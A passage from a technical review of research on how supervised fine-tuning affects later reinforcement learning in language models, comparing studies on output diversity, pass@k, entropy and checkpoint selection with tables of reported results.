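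The base model hardly ever verified its work either, but reinforcement learning can build on very rare behaviours. Each training batch contained 8,192 rollouts from 1,024 problems, so a behaviour that occurs in one response in 200 would still appear about 40 times per batch. Thousands of SFT demonstrations that go straight to the answer could make it much rarer than that. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Zeng and colleagues reported pass@k only for the run from the base model. In that run, reinforcement learning raised pass@k on two competition benchmarks by between 13 and 30 points at every k up to 128, so it did more than make the base model's frequent answers more frequent.

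### Most of the loss comes within the first epoch

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on OpenHermes-2.5, a general dataset of instructions and responses, and ran the same reinforcement learning on mathematics from seven starting points. One epoch took about 800 steps. Each score is the best its run reached within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

| SFT steps | Epochs of SFT | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
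|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.0% | 70.6% | 45.0% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 93.0% | 69.4% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 0.03 | 92.6% | 65.2% | 38.4% | 44.6% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 90.3% | 59.0% | 26.9% | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 88.9% | 48.8% | 18.1% | 34.4% |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 89.8% | 49.0% | 20.3% | 33.5% |
| 4,000 | 5 | 87.7% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 34.0% |

The small loss after ten steps may not be real. It comes partly from AIME 2024, where the base model's run scored 16.7% with a single attempt per problem but averaged 13.1% over 32 attempts. That difference is far too small to explain the later losses.

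Memorising one answer per prompt can't explain most of the damage from SFT. Memorisation should do little harm in the first epoch and more with each repetition, but here the average fell by about 11 points within the first quarter of an epoch and hardly changed between 1,000 and 4,000 steps.

A change in the model's habits fits the results better. The runs from fine-tuned checkpoints still solved nearly all of GSM8K, where a few steps of arithmetic are enough, but their score on the AMC competition problems fell by more than half. General SFT may have taught the model to answer briefly or displaced some of its mathematical knowledge. Zeng and colleagues didn't publish the checkpoints' scores from before reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much of the gap was already there. Some of the runs might also have caught up if they had trained for more than 100 iterations.

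Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best with no SFT, but their other experiments show that this depends on the reward and the difficulty of the problems. Developers often use SFT to teach a model to put its answer in a fixed format. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a correct answer earned the full reward in any format the checking program could read. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for the wrong format, training collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that follows instructions poorly. Training also collapsed for Mistral-7B on the harder MATH problems, because the model seldom earned any reward. Mistral-7B learned only when it was trained on GSM8K and the easiest MATH problems. A short SFT stage might have helped in either case, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

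### Poor demonstrations

Reinforcement learning after SFT can also perform worse than reinforcement learning alone because the demonstrations were bad. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *VideoAuto-R1*, give this explanation for their results with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images and videos. They trained the model with GRPO both directly and after fine-tuning it on an existing dataset of video questions with written reasoning.

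| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 67.1% | 54.7% |
| SFT | 60.1% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| RL | 66.1% | 71.2% | 56.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7% | 64.3% | 53.5% |

SFT lowered the model's accuracy on all three benchmarks, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues argue that low-quality reasoning distorted the behaviour of an already strong model and left reinforcement learning with a poor starting point.

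On VideoMME, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 1.6 points after SFT and by almost nothing without it. The final gap of 4.4 points therefore comes from accuracy lost during SFT, and there is no sign that SFT made the model harder to train. On MVBench, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 4.1 points without SFT and by only 0.3 after it, as expected if SFT had limited exploration. But nobody measured the diversity of the model's answers or repeated the experiment with better demonstrations, which would have tested this explanation directly.

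### Starting from different stages of pretraining

In the experiments with Mistral and Qwen2.5-VL, the model was already capable before SFT. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) examined much weaker starting points. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them from mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From these checkpoints they ran GRPO alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO, training each model until it stopped improving. The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which has an average of 23 worked solutions per problem, but the standard SFT runs used only one for each.

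On problems like those in GSM8K, reinforcement learning worked very early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning on pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32, without training on written solutions. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues left these out of the reported scores.

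They also followed pass@1 and pass@32 through each stage of training from the same pretraining checkpoint:

- **RL alone:** both pass@1 and pass@32 rose.
- **SFT, then RL:** SFT raised pass@1 and raised pass@32 considerably. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32.

Other researchers had argued that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model, raising the probability of answers it could already produce without adding new ones. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern only when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They conclude that SFT constrains exploration, and that researchers had mistakenly attributed its effect to reinforcement learning.

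The results of Bansal and colleagues support a weaker claim, that SFT raised pass@32 so much that reinforcement learning had less left to add. SFT didn't reduce coverage in this experiment, at least up to 32 samples, and both routes ended at about the same level. Bansal and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also added less because both stages used the same questions, so after SFT the model had already seen a solution to every problem it met in reinforcement learning. A model that has learned those solutions has less to discover, whether or not its outputs have become narrower.

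SFT also clearly outperformed reinforcement learning alone on MATH, which has harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data closed the gap, but a 4-billion-parameter model gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one did. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem didn't change the final result either. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, by contrast, after 100 training steps, average accuracy was about 6 points higher with 32 rollouts per problem than with 8. Bansal and colleagues trained to convergence, which may be why the number of rollouts no longer mattered.

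The two methods differed more clearly in their side effects. SFT lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, even when it used all the available solutions, while reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged. This supports the idea that forgetting causes some of the harm from SFT, separately from any loss of diversity.

Bansal and colleagues also ran both methods at once. At every step they computed one update from demonstrations and another from the model's own rollouts, then applied the average. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 at every pretraining checkpoint they tested, and it preserved the model's other abilities. Its pass@1 was lower than that of SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

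### Using less SFT

If SFT is useful in small amounts and harmful in large ones, the obvious remedy is to do less of it. Meta described such a recipe when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It removed easy examples from the SFT data, fine-tuned lightly on the rest, and then ran online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from samples it generates during training. Meta's stated reason was that SFT could restrict exploration in the later stage. Removing easy examples is consistent with experiments by Chen, Raventós and colleagues, in which easy problems reduced coverage the most. But Meta published no ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure its effect, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

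*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026) uses the term "distributional forgetting" for a model's drift from the base model's distribution during SFT. It proposes stopping SFT early and changing the loss so that each token's weight depends on the probability the model already gives it. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the *VideoAuto-R1* group) object that early stopping assumes developers can recognise when to stop, when they often have to run reinforcement learning from several checkpoints to find out, which is expensive. They tried instead to repair a checkpoint that had already received too much SFT.

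The mathematics experiments used EvoLM-4B, whose pretraining data exclude the test problems. The researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics examples and saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 epochs. They kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay (a common technique that stops weights from growing too large) so that the effects of long training would appear in full. Few developers would train for 32 epochs like this, so the experiment shows an extreme case.

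| Checkpoint | Training loss | Token entropy | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less SFT | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Thirty more epochs of training raised pass@1 by only 0.6 points and lowered pass@k by 3.5 points. Cobbe and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2021. The least trained checkpoint had the highest entropy but the lowest pass@k, so choosing a checkpoint for its high entropy would have been a mistake here.

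After reinforcement learning, the model with 2 epochs of SFT outperformed the model with 32 epochs, although it had started slightly lower. On five mathematics benchmarks, the 2-epoch model improved from 10.8% to 20.0%, and the 32-epoch model improved from 11.8% to 17.5%. Both models were trained on the same examples in the same order, so only the length of SFT differed.

### Loss of plasticity

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a loss of plasticity, in which neural networks gradually become harder to train as they learn one task after another. They found that 32 epochs of SFT had moved a small share of the weights very far from their original values. During reinforcement learning, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, yet its weights changed less.

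A lack of variety among the rollouts does not easily explain the large gradients on its own, because groups with identical rewards contribute no gradient from the reward. One possible reason the weights changed little is that the optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so large gradients that keep changing direction mostly cancel out. The over-trained model may therefore have had both an overconfident policy and weights that were difficult to improve even when the rewards provided a signal.

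Their repair method, Rejuvenation, has two steps. The first step averages weights equally, as Dang and colleagues did, but uses the base model instead of the early SFT checkpoint.

The second step resets individual neurons. Liu and colleagues run the base model and the over-trained model on the same sample responses and find the positions where their entropies differ most. Most of the tokens at these positions are logical connectives, and few are calculations or facts. At each position, they estimate how much every neuron adds to the logit of the token in the response. They then restore the base model's weights in the 1% of neurons that add the most.

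The table compares the scores before and after the same reinforcement learning. The other subjects are three multiple-choice benchmarks on science and general knowledge.

| Starting point | Maths before RL | Maths after RL | Other subjects before RL | Other subjects after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8% | 20.0% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| 32 epochs | 11.8% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base | – | 19.3% | – | 14.8% |
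| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 8.1% | 19.7% | 2.8% | 15.3% |

The repaired model started with the lowest scores and ended well above the unrepaired one, so starting accuracy was a poor guide to what reinforcement learning could achieve. Most of the improvement came from averaging. Resetting 1% of the neurons for each token raised the overall average only from 17.0% to 17.5%, and resetting 0.5% or 4% gave worse results than averaging alone. Liu and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks as the main results, so the repaired model's half-point advantage over the model with 2 epochs of SFT may come from choosing the best setting.

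A second experiment with Qwen3-8B gave mixed results. It used τ-bench, in which a model uses software tools to help simulated customers, and all the training was on retail cases. After reinforcement learning, the lightly trained model succeeded in 78.3% of retail cases, the over-trained model in 70.3% and the repaired model in 77.0%. The over-trained model did best on airline cases, succeeding in 19.9%, while the lightly trained model succeeded in 16.1% and the repaired model in 17.5%.

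These results are good evidence that too much SFT can reduce the gains from reinforcement learning, but they don't show that lost diversity is the cause. Averaging with the base model makes the outputs more varied, but it also brings back the base model's knowledge and undoes the largest changes to the weights, and any of these could explain the recovery.

### Too little SFT

Stopping SFT early can also leave a model without the skills it needs for reinforcement learning. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied this with questions about invented people, so that the answers couldn't come from pretraining. The target questions required the model to combine facts it had to memorise from the SFT data with facts that appeared only in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to recall who her business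 partner is and what he does for a living.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on the two component skills separately, recalling facts and reading them from the prompt. They then trained it with GRPO on questions that combined them. In one experiment they started reinforcement learning from four points in the SFT stage:

- **1,000 steps (training loss 0.44):** the model hadn't yet learned the component skills well, and it generalised poorly after reinforcement learning.
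- **2,000 steps (0.16):** the results after reinforcement learning were far better, although the model's accuracy before it had improved only moderately.
- **3,000 steps (0.05):** the results reached their peak.
- **4,000 steps (0.0004):** the model had almost memorised the training data, but the results were about as good as at 3,000 steps.

Between 3,000 and 4,000 steps, the model's average entropy on the test questions fell from 0.129 to 0.071. Cheng and colleagues conclude that starting from a more confident model doesn't necessarily hinder reinforcement learning. The training loss at 4,000 steps was even lower than that of Liu and colleagues' over-trained model, so a loss close to zero doesn't by itself mean a checkpoint is unusable.

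The tasks may explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues generated their solutions from a few sentence templates, and each question has essentially one correct chain of facts. A model that puts nearly all its probability on this chain loses few useful alternatives. A competition problem may have several approaches worth trying, and the one the model uses most often may not work. Their model's entropy was also still about three times as high as that of the over-trained EvoLM model, although values from such different texts are only roughly comparable.

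Cheng and colleagues also compared two models that had nearly the same entropy but had learned different things. One was the model with the component skills. They fine-tuned the other directly on 30% of the combined questions, after which its entropy was 0.072. Both models then received the same reinforcement learning on the other 70%. The model with the component skills generalised much better to questions with relationships that had never appeared in its training questions, however the researchers divided the data. In one comparison over three training runs, its average accuracy on such questions was 48.8%, compared with 31.5% for the other model.

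Reinforcement learning after SFT on the component skills raised pass@k even at 512 samples, which contradicts the general claim by Bansal and colleagues that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model after SFT. After SFT on the combined questions, the gain had practically disappeared by 32 samples. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' explanation for their own result, that a model has little left to discover during reinforcement learning when SFT has already taught it the same kind of problem.

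## Predicting the result of reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model

Running reinforcement learning from every SFT checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so most developers choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested whether this accuracy predicts the result of reinforcement learning, and whether anything else predicts it better. Their paper appeared in October 2025 and then at ICLR 2026.

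Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on mathematical reasoning traces from stronger models. They then trained each model with GRPO for three epochs, using 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The problems for reinforcement learning came from MATH for Llama and from the DeepScaleR collection for the other two. The final score was pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to olympiad problems, with 64 samples per problem. A single reinforcement learning run took up to five days on eight GPUs, and they report training hundreds of models and using more than a million GPU hours overall.

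### More examples and more epochs

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues drew each model's SFT examples from a single dataset and varied the number of examples and epochs. Mistral's score after SFT rose for up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Qwen3's score after reinforcement learning fell with more SFT, even though SFT had raised its accuracy well above the base model's. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest SFT accuracy would have wasted computation on Mistral and lowered Qwen3's final score.

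In most of the experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples gave better results than training for one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. This fits the results of Chen, Raventós and colleagues with worked solutions, where coverage rose between the first and third epochs.

In some comparisons with Llama on MATH-500, the model that scored lower after SFT scored higher after reinforcement learning. After SFT, a model trained on examples without repetition was 5% behind one trained repeatedly on a smaller set, but after reinforcement learning it was about 6% ahead. Some of the runs with repeated data also used a larger learning rate, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

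### Short and long solutions

In the other experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed at one epoch and varied the data. They selected the shortest solutions (about 700 tokens), the longest (about 8,000), a random sample or a mixture.

Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random sample, but led to a lower score after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are close to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains little of the reasoning ability it needs later. This explanation concerns skill rather than diversity. Short solutions also tend to belong to easy problems, so the experiment varied length and difficulty together.

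Qwen3's final score improved after SFT on the longest solutions, and it improved most after SFT on 10,000 of the longest and 10,000 of the shortest combined. Other selections of solutions lowered the final score considerably, although all of them had raised accuracy before reinforcement learning.

### Held-out loss and pass@64

Kang and colleagues propose two measurements that developers can make before reinforcement learning. One is the cross-entropy loss on examples held out from the SFT dataset. With repeated epochs, this loss eventually rises, even while accuracy is still improving. This can happen because accuracy depends on the answers the model samples, while the loss depends on the probability it gives to the solution in the held-out example. If the probability of one token in that solution drops from 30% to 1%, the loss on that token rises from 1.2 to 4.6, but the model may still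 reach the right answer with different wording.

Held-out losses aren't comparable between models trained on different datasets if each model is tested on examples from its own dataset. Short, routine solutions are easier to predict than long ones, so a model may have a low loss only because its test examples are easy to predict.

Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, because every model attempts the same test problems. Kang and colleagues estimated it from 256 samples per problem. They chose pass@64 because GRPO can't make progress on a problem without at least one correct rollout, and because other researchers had argued that GRPO mainly turns pass@k into pass@1. The value 64 is also close to the 48 attempts the model makes at each training problem (16 rollouts in each of three epochs), so pass@64 roughly measures how many problems of similar difficulty the model would solve at least once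 during the run, even without improving.

They compared the measurements by their Spearman rank correlation with the final score. The correlation is 1 if a measurement puts the models in the same order as their final scores, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the loss, they ranked the models by the final score it predicted, so a positive correlation is good for the loss too.

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
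|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 ranked the models better than pass@1 in all four comparisons. Predicting the final score was harder. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to some of the models, used it to predict the scores of the rest, and calculated R², the share of the variation in final scores that the predictions explained. In the experiment on examples and epochs, with half of the Mistral models used for fitting, R² was 0.29 for pass@1, 0.57 for pass@64 and 0.79 for held-out loss. These values varied greatly depending on which models were used to fit the line. In the experiment on data selection, pass@64 predicted final scores much more accurately, with an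 R² of 0.92 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, but each correlation is based on few of them. The experiment on examples and epochs has 16 data points for Llama and 10 for Mistral, and the one on the choice of data has 17 and 12. For the choice of data, the published rank correlations are also averages over three groups of models with similar SFT budgets. Mistral's 12 models average four per group, and swapping two adjacent ranks in a group of four lowers its correlation from 1 to 0.8. Pass@64 has a consistent advantage, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.98 means little.

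The tables also omit Qwen3, the only one of the three models that hadn't been instruction-tuned. Kang and colleagues say they left it out because its final scores were similar whatever SFT it received, though their plots show that some data selections clearly lowered them. Llama and Mistral had probably lost some diversity before the experiments began, so the correlations compare different amounts and kinds of additional SFT and can't show what a base model loses in its first round of SFT.

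For each SFT model, Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times, tested at least four checkpoints from each run, and reported the best score. If sixteen independent measurements differed only by chance, the best would be about 1.8 standard deviations above their average, so the final scores may be too high, especially for models whose results vary a lot. Reporting the best checkpoint also hides any collapse later in the run. A model that improves briefly and then loses output diversity would look as good as one that reaches the same score and stays diverse, which matters when judging how well SFT prepares a model to keep exploring.

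### Skill or diversity

Pass@64 might predict the final score only because it overlaps with pass@1, but the published figures rule this out as a full explanation. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related when a third is held constant. If a is the correlation of pass@64 with the final score, and b that of pass@1, the partial correlation of pass@64 with the final score is at least

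√((a² − b²) / (1 − b²)),

however closely pass@1 and pass@64 are related to each other. In the experiment on examples and epochs, this gives at least 0.88 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral. Among models with the same accuracy, those with higher pass@64 therefore tended to finish higher.

But the extra information in pass@64 could still be about skill. If SFT raises a model's chance of solving a problem from zero to 5%, pass@1 on that problem rises by 5 points and pass@64 by 96, even if every response follows the same method. Pass@k also predicts the result of reinforcement learning when there has been no SFT. Bansal and colleagues found that pretraining checkpoints with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning too, and those checkpoints differed mainly in how much they had learned.

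Kang and colleagues' results show that SFT accuracy alone is not enough to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning, and that coverage helps to predict it. Lost diversity could explain these results, but they didn't measure entropy, distinct answers or any other form of diversity directly. More epochs or different data can also change a model's skill, confidence, earlier knowledge and weight size together. The results would look much the same if overtrained models had forgotten how to solve some of the harder problems.

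The gap between pass@k and pass@1 is closer to a measure of diversity, because it removes some of the effect of accuracy. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the model with 2 epochs of SFT had a larger gap than the one with 32, and it also gained more from reinforcement learning. The gap still depends partly on accuracy, since a model that solves every problem on every try has a gap of zero and needs no exploration.

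### One held-out set for several datasets

Held-out loss can be used to compare fine-tuning datasets if every model is tested on the same examples. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets of between 1,000 and 889,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and recorded the lowest loss each model reached on 199 held-out traces. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning and fitted a curve to each model's scores to estimate the ceiling it would approach with unlimited training. The lowest loss had a correlation of −0.92 with this ceiling, so models with a lower loss after fine-tuning tended to have a higher ceiling.

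With Llama3.2-3B, the correlation between the lowest loss and the best score reached was −0.96, but reinforcement learning contributed little to it. The model fine-tuned on 1,000 traces scored 24.2% before reinforcement learning and 25.0% after it, while the one fine-tuned on 889,000 traces scored 67.7% and 70.4%. The loss mostly predicted accuracy after SFT, which developers could have measured directly. SFT accuracy predicted the final score well here because Ding and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the lowest loss in each case. This excluded the overtrained models that had made Kang and colleagues' accuracy rankings misleading.

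Ding and colleagues also used the loss to decide when to stop SFT. With the largest dataset, the estimated ceiling for Qwen2.5-7B was 80.7% after a short SFT stage and 84.0% once the loss had levelled off. Most datasets gave their best results while the loss was within 2% of its minimum. With a set of 102,000 easier traces, the ceiling peaked slightly later, when the loss had begun to rise again. The ceiling dropped rapidly once the loss was more than 10% above the minimum.

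Even a small rise in held-out loss can precede worse results from reinforcement learning. *SignalReasoner* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model for mathematics in wireless communication, whose held-out loss rose by only about 4%, from 0.684 to 0.71. The paper reports noticeably lower accuracy after reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint than from an earlier one, and attributes this to lower entropy and less exploration. The two checkpoints may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison is better evidence for stopping earlier than for that explanation.

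### Similar pass@64, different results

Pass@64 failed to predict the result of reinforcement learning in one programming study. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for 1 to 5.8 epochs. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO from each of five checkpoints, with three random seeds. Before reinforcement learning, pass@64 was between 89.7% and 93.2% at every checkpoint, but the results afterwards varied widely.

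| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL, separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest pass@1 produced the worst result in reinforcement learning. Entropy before reinforcement learning was a better predictor, and its rank correlation with the best pass@10 during training was 0.69. Aphale and Liu conclude that the checkpoints differed in how reliably they sampled solutions, not in which problems they could solve.

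The size of the effect is uncertain. The best scores during training, estimated from 20 samples per problem, differ by 32.5 points between the shortest and longest SFT. In the separate evaluation, with 128 samples per problem, the difference is only 4.4 points. The model with 5.8 epochs scored higher after training than at its best during training, so the two evaluations probably differ in more than the number of samples. Both use only 40 problems. Aphale and Liu also calculated entropy from the prompt alone, without generating a solution, which provides little information about variety later in the response.

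Aphale and Liu's explanation is that low entropy makes the rollouts nearly identical, which leaves GRPO without a gradient. With eight rollouts per group, more than half of the groups have uniform rewards if the chance of success is below 8.3%. The most overtrained model began above this threshold, but in one run its accuracy fell to 8.5% after 50 steps of GRPO and to 2.0% after 200. Missing gradients could explain why a model stops improving, but not why it loses most of its accuracy. Aphale and Liu suggest that optimiser momentum and weight decay caused the rest of the loss. Unstable training seems at least as likely, and it could have started before most groups had uniform rewards.

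The second model they tested, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such decline. Its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 between 1 and 5.8 epochs, yet its best pass@10 stayed between 86.1% and 89.1%. Lower entropy doesn't have to hurt if the model still succeeds often enough. This model's pass@1 before reinforcement learning was at least 35%, so most groups would have contained both correct and incorrect programs.

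Raising entropy directly didn't help either. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing to the most overtrained Qwen model. This form of SFT gives some probability to every token in the vocabulary, including nonsensical ones. The model's pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose to 60.0%, but its pass@10 during reinforcement learning never exceeded 21.4%. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1 for the same model and problems, so either the evaluations aren't comparable or the model had lost most of its accuracy by the first test, after 50 steps. This was a single run, and more useful kinds of variety might still help.

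### Comparing checkpoints of similar accuracy

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared checkpoints of robotics models that had learned tasks from demonstrations and had similar pass@1 before reinforcement learning. Among them, pass@k at large k predicted the result of reinforcement learning better than pass@1 did. An earlier checkpoint with higher pass@k reached a higher success rate than the final one after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Starting accuracy therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the checkpoints could still differ in which tasks they had learned to solve occasionally.

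The rule didn't hold for all checkpoints. Much earlier checkpoints had lower pass@1 but higher pass@k, and whether they overtook the later ones depended on the task and on how long reinforcement learning continued.

When pass@k helps developers choose a good checkpoint, the reason may be something other than diversity. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) used pass@k and the length of rollouts to choose among SFT checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning collapsed when it started from the two checkpoints that were poor choices by this criterion, those after 1 and 16 epochs. The 16-epoch checkpoint had higher pass@1 than the chosen 8-epoch checkpoint, but it also had a mismatch about five times as large between the probabilities that the model's sampling software and its training software assigned to the same text. GRPO uses these probabilities to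 calculate its updates, so the mismatch could have destabilised training even if the rollouts were varied.

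## Two models from one base: the training stage at which diversity is lost

Most of the experiments on choosing a checkpoint measured how often a model succeeds rather than how much its answers vary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures variety directly, after every training stage, in two Olmo 3 models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the training data and the weights from each stage.

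One of the two models, Think, writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million traces generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The last stage was reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO. The other model, Instruct, answers without a trace. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint. Its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. The study also includes six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

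The 15 tasks cover summaries, programming, mathematics and other reasoning, instruction following, story writing, and questions on which people hold different views. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, removed any reasoning trace, and compared the remaining texts in four ways:

- **Wording:** the number of different sequences of one to five tokens, relative to the number expected from random draws.
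- **Meaning:** one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers, after a separate model has turned each answer into a vector. The score is 0 if all the answers mean the same.
- **Logic:** how far the answers imply or contradict one another, according to a classifier. The score is 0 if they all imply each other, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if they mostly conflict.
- **Effective number of answers:** a score from 1 to 16, calculated from the same vectors as the measure of meaning, so the two aren't independent.

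The table uses the measure of meaning, averaged over the tasks. Each change is a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came in SFT. Instruct still had 62% of the base model's diversity after SFT and then lost more than a third of that in DPO. Much of this loss would not have shown up in a count of different words. Think's stories used far more varied wording than the base model's (0.80 compared with 0.23), but their diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

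The researchers attribute Think's sharp fall in diversity to its SFT data, which came from only two teachers and so contained similar answers. They report that Think lost more than Instruct in SFT on all 15 tasks, but by their own scores Instruct lost more on two. The two-teacher explanation is plausible, but the lineages also differ in their starting points, answer format and preference data, and each had a single training run. Nobody isolated the effect of the number of teachers by training a third model on traces from ten teachers with everything else unchanged.

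The high figure for RL-Zero is less impressive because a model that hardly changes in training will keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

The researchers also checked whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They gave Think an empty reasoning trace, so that it answered at once. Its accuracy on algebra problems fell from 77% to 49%, but its answers to them became no more varied, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights. Summaries did become more varied, although the researchers say that diversity didn't recover on any task. On Reddit posts, for example, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse, so part of the added variety may come from poor writing.

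### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right ones

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. To separate the two kinds of loss, the researchers took six benchmarks with checkable answers and calculated diversity of meaning twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones, for problems with at least two correct answers. The share of the loss that affects good answers is then

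share = fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers.

The rest comes from removing wrong answers, which the researchers call quality control. The table shows results for the final Instruct model, with shares calculated from the published averages.

| Benchmark | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of loss among correct answers |
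|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's own figures are 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval, which roughly match these averages. Its figure of 38% for MBPP doesn't match the average for either model (Think's share is 65%).

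In mathematics, roughly a third of the lost diversity was variety in wrong answers, and the rest was a real narrowing among correct ones. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model seldom solved those problems, which left few correct programs to compare. The calculation also uses different problems for different models. The base model has two correct answers mainly on the easier problems, and if these allow less variety, the method understates the narrowing. The method may instead overstate it if a trained model has only settled on one layout and tone for its solutions, because the measure would count that as a loss even if the mathematics is as varied as before.

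The model with more diverse correct answers gained more from repeated sampling. Think with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics each solved 49% of the algebra problems in one try, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse. A majority vote over 16 answers added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think. Within 16 tries, the RL-Zero model solved 79% of the problems and Think solved 68%. But Think hadn't been trained to answer without reasoning, which may have hurt it on the harder problems.

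### What reinforcement learning gave back

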